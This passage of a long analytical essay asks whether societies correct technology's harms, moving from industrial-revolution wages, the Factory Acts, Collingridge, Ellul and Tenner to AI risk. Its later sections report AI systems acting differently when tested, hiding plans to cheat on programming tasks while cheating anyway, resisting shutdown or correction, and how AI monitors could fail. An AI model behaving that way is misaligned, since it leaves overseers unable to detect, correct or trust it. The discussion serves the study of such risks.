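Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. He recalculated the growth in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39 per cent instead of 46. Estimates of real wage growth over the same sixty years range from 12 to 46.5 per cent, depending on which wages and prices historians use. The highest estimate, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, would mean that wages grew faster than output per worker and there was no pause. Allen thinks Clark's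 price index is flawed, but even when he uses it he still finds a pause, though a smaller one.

Crafts also points out that how far wages lagged behind output per worker depends on the prices used to measure them. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Earnings rose by 27 per cent measured against the prices of what workers bought, but by 40 per cent measured against the prices of what the economy produced. The two measures differ because the prices of manufactured goods such as cotton cloth fell faster than the prices of the things workers bought. On Crafts' figures, workers' share of national income barely changed, from 61 per cent in 1770 to 60 per cent in 1860, while capitalists gained at the expense of landlords. Workers' lives improved slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly and a fast-growing population held wages down.

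Neither account gives organised labour the main role, and the dates also fit Acemoglu and Johnson's argument poorly. Parliament lifted its ban on trade unions in 1824 but gave them secure legal status only in 1871, and few working men could vote before 1867. By then real wages had been rising for more than thirty years. Organisation could still help explain why wages outpaced output after 1860, a period for which Allen's model is less accurate. Allen attributes the model's errors to trade and emigration.

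The averages also hide people for whom no correction came. Handloom weavers did very well when machines made yarn cheap, but then factories installed power looms. According to Crafts, weavers' money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) suggests that the weavers were probably the reason the economist David Ricardo gave up his belief that machinery must help workers. The weavers knew what was hurting them and repeatedly petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, but Parliament refused. Other people's wages eventually rose, but that did not compensate the weavers.

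### The Factory Acts

Organised pressure has a stronger claim to credit for shorter working hours. Richard Arkwright opened the first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and mills were soon employing young children for twelve hours a day or more. Parliament responded in stages:

- **1802:** it limited pauper apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours a day, and left enforcement to local visitors.
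- **1819:** it banned children under nine from cotton mills, again without effective inspection.
- **1833:** it extended the ban to most textile mills, limited children under thirteen to nine hours a day, and appointed four inspectors.
- **1844:** it limited women's hours and required owners to fence dangerous machinery.
- **1847:** it set a ten-hour day for women and for young people under eighteen.
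- **1867:** it extended the rules to many other industries.

The first two laws probably did little to reduce the harm, because almost nobody checked whether mill owners obeyed them. If the 1833 law was the first to make much difference, the response delay was about sixty years, longer than the working life of many of the children. Cloth buyers had no reason to shorten the delay, since they did not work in the mills and could not tell from the cloth who had made it.

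Workers campaigned for these laws through local committees, but most of them couldn't vote. They needed allies in Parliament, including the evangelical Lord Ashley, the mill owner John Fielden and landowners who disliked manufacturers. Polanyi credited the 1847 law to enlightened reactionaries. The weavers and the factory children both suffered visible harm. One difference is that reformers could protect the children without stopping the machines, whereas a minimum wage for weavers would have required Parliament to act against cheaper cloth.

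### Institutions that can find their own errors

Laws like these also need revision when they fail. In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari asks what lets an institution discover that it is wrong, and contrasts the Catholic Church with science. The Church has apologised for what some of its members did but has great difficulty admitting that the institution itself or its scripture was mistaken. A scientist can make a career by showing that other scientists were wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with a structure that textbooks called impossible. Colleagues, including the two-time Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, ridiculed him. But other laboratories confirmed the finding, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

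Courts, journals and electorates correct errors in similar ways. The side that loses a case has a strong motive to look for mistakes in the judgment, and different judges decide the appeal. A journal publishes methods and data so that rivals can check them, and it can retract an article. Voters can dismiss a government, provided that reporters and an opposition party are free to tell them what it did. In each case, the people looking for the error didn't make it and can't be silenced by those who did.

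An institution loses the ability to correct itself when that independence goes. Harari describes how rulers who want to escape correction attack the courts and the press, often while still holding elections. Each success leaves fewer people able to resist the next step. He compares two nuclear accidents. News of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania reached the public within hours. In 1986 the Soviet government suppressed the news from Chernobyl until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. Officials in both countries knew about the accidents, but Soviet officials kept the information from people who could act on it.

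Harari admits that an institution that corrects itself by repeatedly exposing its own mistakes may lose the trust it needs to keep order. He thinks this is less of a danger for science, partly because keeping order is not its job. His account covers errors that an institution can recognise, but a parliament with free elections and a free press can still ignore a harm to people who have no vote, as Britain's did with the weavers.

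### Does the view predict anything?

This kind of theory can easily become circular. If someone calls a harm "hard to see" only because people took decades to respond, that label can't explain the delay. A fair test would have people rate many harms on Nielsen's conditions without knowing how each turned out, then compare the ratings with the response delays. Nielsen knew the outcomes when he chose his examples, so they illustrate his view but don't test it.

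His conditions would at least allow such a test. Anyone can ask in advance whether the buyer or somebody else bears the harm, how long an injury takes to appear and whether an instrument can measure it. For the British mills, these questions lead to the correct prediction that the market would not shorten children's hours. They are much less useful for predicting when a law will pass. Nielsen's rule that people respond better to worse threats doesn't settle the timing either, since he considers the response to climate change and nuclear weapons insufficient.

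Power is even harder to judge in advance. After almost any reform, a historian can find an organised group that wanted it. If the explanation includes the landowners who voted for the ten-hour day as well as the workers who campaigned for it, it is close to the claim that reforms happen when enough powerful people support them. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about wages is more specific and therefore more useful, but British wages rose before workers had much power, which is evidence against its strongest form. The view as a whole is a better guide to where markets will fail to correct a harm than to when anyone else will step in.

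### What it predicts for AI

If this view is right, companies will quickly correct the harms that users see, mostly without new laws. If a chatbot insults its users or a coding tool deletes their files, they can complain, cancel and switch to a competitor. Flattery is harder to correct, even though users can see it, because those who enjoy a chatbot's praise may rate the chatbot highly. The same feedback that removes insults could therefore make flattery worse.

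Companies have much less reason to act when the harm falls on someone other than the user. An employer may be satisfied with an AI screening tool that rejects good candidates, who never learn why. Displaced workers, like the weavers, can see the harm but are not the customers. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* predicts that workers will share the gains from AI only if they have enough political and bargaining power, and notes that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected. Allen's model suggests that investment might eventually raise wages anyway, though perhaps only after decades.

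Nielsen worries most about harms that nobody sees at first. He expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to stay hidden inside the models for a long time and to result from the work of many companies, with no single one responsible. If the view is right, such harms will persist until somebody outside the companies can measure them, trace them and compel a response. It would be wrong if AI companies regularly fixed expensive, hidden harms to outsiders before any law, lawsuit or public pressure gave them a reason to. There would also be reason to doubt it if obvious faults that drove customers away went uncorrected for years.

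## The view that fixes come too late or create new problems

A third group of writers stresses that people may correct a harm badly even when they can see it and have the power to stop it. People may discover the harm only after they have come to depend on the technology that causes it, or they may choose a remedy that does harm of its own.

### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described the first danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this is rarely possible, a difficulty now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Croy recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody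 could foresee what cars would do to the air once millions of people drove them. Now anyone can measure the pollution, but, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at little expense. A town that needs electricity, for example, could build small power stations one at a time and stop if demand turned out lower than expected. It would give up the savings of a single large station, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs money.

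Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that he thought make a technology expensive to change:

- It takes a long time to build, so the first results arrive years after the decision.
- It comes in a few large units, so people can't try one and adjust the next.
- It needs a lot of capital, which the owners lose if they abandon it.
- It depends on specialised infrastructure that has no other use.

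He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A technology also becomes entrenched as other technologies adapt to it, because changing it then means changing them too. Competition adds to the entrenchment when rivals race to improve the same design and stop exploring others. Experts who work for the industry also add to it by shielding the industry from criticism.

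Forecasts can entrench a technology too. Energy planners who fear a shortage more than a surplus build for high demand. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more energy, which makes the high forecast look correct and justifies building more capacity. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worthwhile. In 1908, for example, people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution. A less flexible approach might also be better if the mistakes turn out to be trivial or the need is urgent enough, as in the search for an AIDS cure. He would therefore require only some of the options under development to be easy to correct. He also thinks the dilemma is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in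 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars.

Collingridge answered that people can judge a technology's flexibility from the technology itself, without predicting its effects. This is partly right. A planner can see that a nuclear plant will take many years and a lot of money to build without knowing what might go wrong with it. But the car would have passed most of his tests in 1908, because it was small and a factory could build one quickly. It became hard to change because people later built roads and suburbs for it and arranged their working lives around it. His tests are therefore better at identifying technologies that are rigid from the start than those that become rigid later.

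### Techniques that need more technique

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul thought the problem was more basic than fixes coming too late. He used "technique" to mean both machines and every rational method for making an activity more efficient. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he argued that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies.

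In Ellul's account, a successful technique disrupts whatever surrounds it. People who value efficiency then look for an efficient solution to this new problem, and that solution is another technique. A book on Ellul from Athabasca University Press gives the example of propaganda, which he saw as a technique for helping people adapt to the constant disruption that other techniques cause. Email, a more familiar case, made messages so cheap to send that people needed filters to remove unwanted ones, and then needed ways to recover messages the filters had removed by mistake.

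Ellul called one section of *The Technological System* "The Absence of Feedback". He complained that people respond to harm by adding a technique to compensate for the damage, when they should go back and change the technique that caused it. Harm therefore makes the technical system grow, which is positive feedback.

Julian Simon could have accepted nearly all of this. When coal replaced scarce wood and filled cities with smoke, people developed cleaner fuels, and Simon would have called all of this progress. He and Ellul disagreed about whether people end up better off and freer, and showing that one technique leads to another doesn't settle that. Ellul's argument is also hard to refute, because almost any organised remedy counts as a technique. The best evidence against it is cases in which people gave up a technique. For example, shoe shops in the 1950s used X-rays to check whether shoes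 fitted, but went back to measuring feet when the danger became clear.

### Revenge effects

Edward Tenner, a historian and former science editor at Princeton University Press, collected hundreds of smaller examples in his book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). He called them revenge effects, unforeseen results that cancel some of the benefit a technology was supposed to bring. Hair loss from a cancer drug is a side effect, but it would be a revenge effect if the drug caused another equally deadly cancer. Merrill's (1999) review of the book also describes burglar alarms in Philadelphia, where only 3,000 of 157,000 automatic calls to the police over three years were real. The false alarms took up the time of 58 full-time officers, so the alarms may have protected their owners while increasing crime elsewhere.

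Tenner distinguished five types:

- Rearranging effects move a problem somewhere else. Air conditioning cools a building and heats the street outside.
- Repeating effects occur when people do a task more often instead of saving time. Farnam Street, a blog, gives the example of household appliances, which raised standards of cleanliness so that housework took as long as before.
- Recomplicating effects make a simplified task complicated again. Touch-tone telephones were faster to dial than rotary ones, but callers then had to work through menus and longer codes.
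- Regenerating effects multiply the original problem. During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot missiles that hit Iraqi Scuds over Tel Aviv may have produced more destructive debris than the Scuds would have alone.
- Recongesting effects fill up the space that a technology opens. Drivers fill a new ring road.

Tenner also thought that technology tends to replace sudden disasters with slow, diffuse harm. In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview with Invention & Technology, he mentioned the asbestos curtains that once protected theatre audiences from fire, and the fluorocarbons that replaced explosive gases in refrigerators. A fire or explosion makes everyone look for a remedy, but people need long-term studies and statistics to detect the slower harm, and others may dispute them. He therefore concluded that "the technological dream of a self correcting world is an illusion", in a passage quoted in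 Rollins College's *Why Things Bite Back*.

*Why Things Bite Back*, a critical review in the London Review of Books, points out that these revenge effects have no common mechanism. When farmers spray a pesticide, natural selection favours the insects that survive it, so resistance is expected, but no similar process works against the engineers of a telephone network. Whether something counts as a revenge effect also depends on what one takes the aim to be. Better equipment that makes sport duller is a revenge effect only if the equipment was supposed to make sport more exciting.

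Tenner's examples also can't show how common revenge effects are, because he went looking for them. Eugene Rosa, a professor of environmental policy, complained in a letter that the book neglected pleasant surprises. Tenner agreed that it emphasised the negative, and said this was partly to keep it to a manageable length (Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997)). He did not want people to stop trying things, and he thought disasters often led to great improvements, as when the sinking of the *Titanic* led to better safety at sea.

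Joel Mokyr, who borrowed the term "bite-back" from Tenner, gives the general explanation that the reviewer found missing. Many inventions have what he calls a narrow epistemic base, meaning that they work before anyone understands how or why. People who don't know why something works find it hard to predict what else it will do. One example in his essay for Bocconi University is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. By 2000 it supplied half the nutrients in the world's crops, but it also led to runoff that feeds algae and creates large "dead zones" in coastal waters.

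But chemists understood the Haber-Bosch reaction well. People had failed to anticipate how so much nitrogen would affect the environment after it left the fields. Mokyr's explanation works better if it covers ignorance of a technology's surroundings as well as the technology itself. However, it then applies to almost every invention and no longer helps much to identify the dangerous ones.

### Fixes that fail and progress traps

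Some fixes make the original problem worse. Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) describes this pattern, called "fixes that fail", with a diagram of two feedback loops. For example, farmers short of water may drill deeper wells. Drilling quickly reduces the shortage that prompted it, which is a negative feedback loop. But the extra pumping gradually lowers the water table and dries out the wells, so the farmers drill deeper still, which is a positive feedback loop.

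Because the second loop is slow, the fix looks like a success at first, and someone who checked too soon would wrongly conclude that it had worked. A manager who orders it may win promotion, and a successor may take the blame when the problem returns. Still, delayed harm doesn't make every fix a failure. If the deeper wells supply 100 extra units of water a year and their side effects eventually reduce that gain by 20, the farmers still have 80 more units than before.

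In *A Short History of Progress* (2004), the Canadian writer Ronald Wright applied a similar idea to whole civilisations. A society enters a "progress trap" when its ingenuity creates a problem that it lacks the resources or the political will to solve. In ancient Sumer, irrigation fed a growing population but slowly left salt in the soil, until the land could no longer produce the harvests people relied on. They could not easily give up irrigation, because the population had grown too large to live without it. Leaders may also refuse necessary changes that threaten their own position. Wright thought the European conquest of the Americas had given one civilisation a reprieve by supplying new resources, and that no such reserve remains. Von Neumann had made much the same point about room to expand.

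After a civilisation collapses, it is easy to describe its reliance on a technology as a trap. Farmers in Egypt also relied on irrigation, but the Nile's annual floods washed salt out of the soil, and their civilisation lasted for thousands of years. To predict whether a modern society will resemble Egypt or a civilisation that collapsed, we would need to know how fast the damage is growing and whether people could still manage without the technology.

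### In defence of the technological fix

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, popularised the term "technological fix" in the 1960s. He meant it as praise for technology that solves a social problem without requiring people to behave differently. For example, persuading millions of drivers to take more care is slow and uncertain, but a few manufacturers can build safer cars. Weinberg admitted that such fixes often leave the deeper problem in place, but he thought they were worth having because they give people more time to deal with it.

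Buying time is also a standard recommendation for avoiding fixes that fail, provided people use the time to work on the cause. They may not, because relieving the symptom also relieves the pressure to do more. People can also undo a fix by changing their behaviour in response to it. Tenner said that early buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers who used the brakes to drive faster. But he rejected the theory that people always cancel out safety gains by taking more risks.

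Weinberg's most extreme example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made war between great powers too destructive to fight. No two countries with hydrogen bombs have fought a full-scale war since. But the fix works only while every leader with such weapons remains deterred, and a single failure could kill more people than the prevented wars would have.

### The view applied to AI

The physicist Mark Buchanan makes a version of this case in The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025). Drawing on the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw, he argues that people solve a problem by acting on a simplified model of part of the world. The solution often works, but it also affects things the model left out. Better fishing technology, for example, fed more people and then wiped out fish populations. Buchanan thinks AI companies are repeating the mistake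 by releasing untested systems as fast as they can. Their competition also draws money and researchers into large language models and away from other approaches that might prove more important, as Collingridge would have expected.

Buchanan doesn't oppose AI, but he wants developers to anticipate problems and regulation that leaves time to correct them. To show how easily an optimist can overlook a consequence, he cites Marc Andreessen, who imagined everyone on Earth using 1,000 times as much clean energy as people in rich countries use now. Buchanan replies that this would warm the planet about 30 times faster than at present and kill everyone within a few years.

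Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, published in March 2026, is more pessimistic. It argues that four tendencies reinforce one another:

1. Competition drives innovation faster than regulation.
2. New technologies spread, including to people who will misuse them.
3. Every powerful technology can do both good and harm.
4. Nobody can effectively recall a technology after its release.

The essay predicts, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, that AI will be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. It concludes that progress will probably move into areas people cannot control, whatever anyone intends.

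The essay presents these tendencies as conjectures that have survived attempts to refute them, but the last one is too strong. Countries have nearly stopped making CFCs, even though people still know how to make them. A company can switch off or alter an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. On the spread of technology, the essay notes that nine states now have nuclear weapons, but this took about sixty years, and treaties helped to slow it. A delay that long would be very valuable if the main difficulty is finding out about harm in time.

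Mokyr is less worried, though he thinks nobody yet knows enough about AI to estimate its effects. He expects criminals and autocrats to find ways around each new safeguard, much as insects become resistant to pesticides. He doesn't see how this could threaten human survival, but he fears it could destroy democratic society by eroding trust.

### Whether the new problems are smaller

Even if every fix creates a new problem, people may still be making progress. Suppose a problem does 100 units of harm and each fix replaces it with a problem half as harmful. After five fixes, about 3 units of harm remain. If each new problem is instead a fifth more harmful than the last, the harm grows to about 249 units. Technology keeps creating new problems in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't show whether the harm is falling or rising.

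Telling them apart requires a net account, which compares a technology's total harm and benefit with what would have happened without it. For fertiliser, that means weighing the food people grew with it against the dead zones, the cost of cleaning them up and any harm from the clean-up. It also means working out what the twentieth century would have been like without synthetic fertiliser. Many people now alive would never have been born, and economists don't agree on how to count them in such an account.

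Some benefits and harms are also hard to express in the same unit. In the late 1970s, faster medical evacuation in the United States greatly reduced deaths from serious head injuries, so many more people survived with severe brain damage and needed daily care. The London Review of Books presents this as a typical case of an acute problem becoming a chronic one. But most of those people would otherwise have died, and whether the new problem is smaller than the old one depends on how one weighs their lives against the burden of care.

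Rare disasters make the historical record misleading. Suppose a technology saves 1,000 lives every year but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. On average, it would kill 10,000 people a year, ten times as many as it saves. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that a century would pass without the disaster, leaving a record of 100,000 lives saved and none lost. Someone judging the technology only by that record would probably approve of it.

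Judging whether fixes generally work would also require a representative sample of technologies, including mundane ones that people rarely write about. Simon and Tenner each chose evidence that suited their argument. Simon relied heavily on prices, which leave out most pollution, and Tenner collected things that went wrong. Mokyr says that past fixes worked "more often than not", but he gives no count. He also notes that standard productivity measures treat environmental damage as free, so economic growth can't show whether technology's benefits have outweighed its harms.

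In 2011 the economists Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus estimated that the damage from air pollution by American coal-fired power stations exceeded the value the stations added to the economy. This is strong evidence that coal power was under-regulated, but it doesn't show that Americans would have been better off without the electricity, because the value added by a power station leaves out much of what electricity is worth to the people who use it.

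## The view that AI could disable correction

A fourth group of writers accepts that people have often corrected the harm their technologies did. They think this depended on three conditions that nobody had to arrange: people survived their mistakes, faulty machines did not hide their faults, and governments and companies needed ordinary people enough to take notice of them. Advanced AI could remove each of these. The three arguments are independent, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

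### Mistakes nobody survives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot protect people from the worst disasters. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and disasters like Chernobyl because enough of them survived to try something different. With an existential disaster, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

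Bostrom doubted that they would do enough. People struggle to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has seen. Prevention also benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Even an accurate forecast may not help, since the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened although people had predicted it.

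In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark notes that people made many mistakes with fire before inventing the fire extinguisher, the fire alarm and the fire brigade. They could learn this way because no single fire threatened everyone. Tegmark thinks nuclear weapons and superhuman AI are too powerful for the same method, so people need to get them right the first time.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller replied that people lack the power to build something that would annihilate humanity, and that they can recover from the errors science normally involves. He may be right about every technology so far, but his claim also has to hold for technologies nobody has invented yet. Like von Neumann's hope, it relies on past survival.

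Bostrom returned to the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People could not put it back, he writes, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". He thinks they have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

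To show what a black ball might look like, he imagined a different history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. In the imagined history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed physics departments, the students would try to work out the reason, and some would succeed. After explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments would have the political support they needed, but they still couldn't collect all the glass.

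In this story the harm is obvious, everyone knows the cause, and nearly everyone wants to act. The corrective loop fails at its last step because no available response reduces the harm enough. Correction can therefore fail even if many people survive. Bostrom hypothesises that, at some level of technology, civilisation would be extremely likely to be devastated under present forms of government. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

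His remedy has dangers of its own. General protection against black balls like easy nuclear weapons would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, and other kinds would require much stronger global government. Rulers with such powers could suppress the courts and reporters who might expose their mistakes. Bostrom's framework also allows for the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, since he says a vulnerability closes when people develop affordable protection. They disagree about whether such protection will exist in time.

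### A single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises their starting point: nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human interests. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die. The part of their case that concerns correction runs roughly as follows:

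1. Developers can safely learn from an AI system's failures only while it is too weak to overpower people.
2. At some point they will run a system that is strong enough to do so.
3. That system will have abilities and opportunities that the weaker ones lacked, so it may behave differently.
4. If it does overpower people, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.
5. Safety methods that developers worked out on weak systems must therefore succeed on their first use with a strong one.

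Yudkowsky had written more briefly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* pointed out that even if AI improves smoothly, developers still have to generalise from failures they can study to one that "kills the observer".

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. He thinks such failures are common when people do something for the first time. NASA could investigate the loss and send other probes, but the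 victims of a superintelligence could do neither.

According to a comment on *Irretrievability*, critics usually answer that AI developers can learn from earlier failures too. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith develops this answer in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Alignment is the task of avoiding a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith argues that developers can still learn from any failure that doesn't end in catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system attempting to take over. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, as with the moon landing. They usually do so by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the real ones. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 rehearsed almost the whole mission, descending to about 15 kilometres above the moon.

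Neither example shows how often first attempts succeed, but both show that the argument depends on how closely the practice resembles the real thing. A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* says everyone agrees that problems are harder when people can't try repeatedly, but disputes the claim that safe experiments teach people far less about alignment than about other engineering problems. The commenter would bet against that claim.

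A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven for similar reasons. It says the book leaves unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in the matter, since they say critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

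The charge in their title is partly fair, because if every success with a weak system counts as irrelevant, nothing that happens before the final attempt could count against the theory. But people can test the premise about generalisation earlier, by checking whether safety methods that worked on one generation of models still work, without new repairs, on the next and more capable one. Repeated success would make Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less convincing, though it could never rule out a failure at a higher level of ability.

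### Faults that stay hidden

Testing of this kind works only if a system doesn't change its behaviour because someone is testing it. An AI system, unlike a rocket, might do so. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines this possibility. Carlsmith estimated about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and in 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent. He stressed that these numbers were subjective and unstable. The report also devotes a chapter to whether people would correct such power-seeking before it became catastrophic.

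Correction might be easy if a laboratory noticed that a system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and could simply shut it down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up. A system that plans ahead in pursuit of a goal may have a reason to resist correction, even if it hates no one, because people who shut it down or change its goal would prevent it from succeeding.

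The argument that such a system could hide its faults has four steps:

1. Developers judge an AI system mainly by its behaviour, because they cannot directly inspect or choose its goals.
2. A sufficiently capable system can predict which behaviour they will reward and which they will punish.
3. If it is misaligned and has long-term goals, it has a reason to behave well until it can act without being stopped.
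4. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of how it will behave later.

People who expect to catch the problem early rely on warning shots, limited failures that reveal a danger before a much worse failure of the same type. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made this case in 2020, in remarks that Carlsmith quotes. If progress is gradual and the danger is real, Garfinkel said, people should see signs of the danger well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they would stop building systems that failed so alarmingly, and they would have time to work on solutions.

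Carlsmith accepts much of this. Weak systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. Developers can also try to provoke bad behaviour in a contained setting. The earlier the warnings come, the more time people have to understand them. But he thinks it is too optimistic to expect warning shots to be enough.

One reason is that developers may train away the signs of a problem without fixing it. Suppose a model tells 100 lies during training, and its developers detect and penalise 80 of them. They hope to teach it not to lie, but it may learn only to avoid the kinds of lies they can detect, which the penalties help it to identify. In either case the developers would then find no lies, so they could not tell whether the model had become honest or was still telling the other 20, or even more.

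Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, even if the systems are no safer. A parent easily spots a small child's lies, but would find it much harder to spot those of an adult who was far better at strategy. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop. If it makes fewer attempts for that reason, developers may conclude that the earlier ones were mistakes that a more intelligent system doesn't make. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short even if AI improves gradually, because a system that understands enough to recognise the benefits of power may also recognise the risk of getting caught.

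Finally, people may understand a warning and carry on anyway. Some developers will think the risk is small, and others will accept it for profit or power. If safer methods cost more or make systems less capable, cautious developers will fall behind. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss the issue at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. He grants that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace to its source.

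Later research supports some of this. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that leading models often recognise when they are taking a safety test, and that some behave better when they do. Developers have also looked for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this reasoning has become harder to monitor. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out but often kept cheating, much as Carlsmith had predicted about lies.

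These findings make a clean test result less reassuring, but they do not show that any model is concealing a long-term plan. A model can recognise a test just because it looks artificial, and cheating on a programming task is very different from seeking power. Capable models also still fail in visible ways, however. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems.

### Restraint and better detection

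Carlsmith gives reasons for hope. A serious failure could lead companies to recall products, legislators to pass laws and governments to agree on bans that seem impossible today. People have held back before from technologies they had incentives to pursue. Accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations. Fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. People have also avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. He concludes that such responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

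These cases show that people can give up something useful. They are a less helpful guide to hidden dangers, since nuclear accidents were public and people did not have to discover a fault to object to human cloning. Strong feedback may also push in the wrong direction. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good.

AI could also help people find hidden faults. Carlsmith expects that by the time dangerous systems exist, people will have much better means of detecting and restraining them, including other AI systems. A company might use one model to review everything another does, which no human staff could manage. A misaligned system might also have to compete with other misaligned systems that have different goals.

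The monitor may not be trustworthy either, because if the same training methods produced both models, they may share the same fault. But the monitor can be less capable than the system it watches. Carlsmith mentions systems that do a single specialised task or don't pursue goals at all, which people can check more easily. A company can also plant known examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor finds. This measures how well the monitor detects the kinds of misconduct people have thought of, but a more capable system might come up with others.

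### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose the ability to correct AI even if no system hid anything or disobeyed anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through many ordinary decisions to replace people with something cheaper or better. A shorter version appeared at a machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. Their case has six steps:

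1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
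5. Each system affects the others. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and then use the laws to become wealthier.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer influence their own future, and may be unable to secure even what they need to survive.

Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost all mental work, which would leave people much less work to move to. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to competitors that did not.

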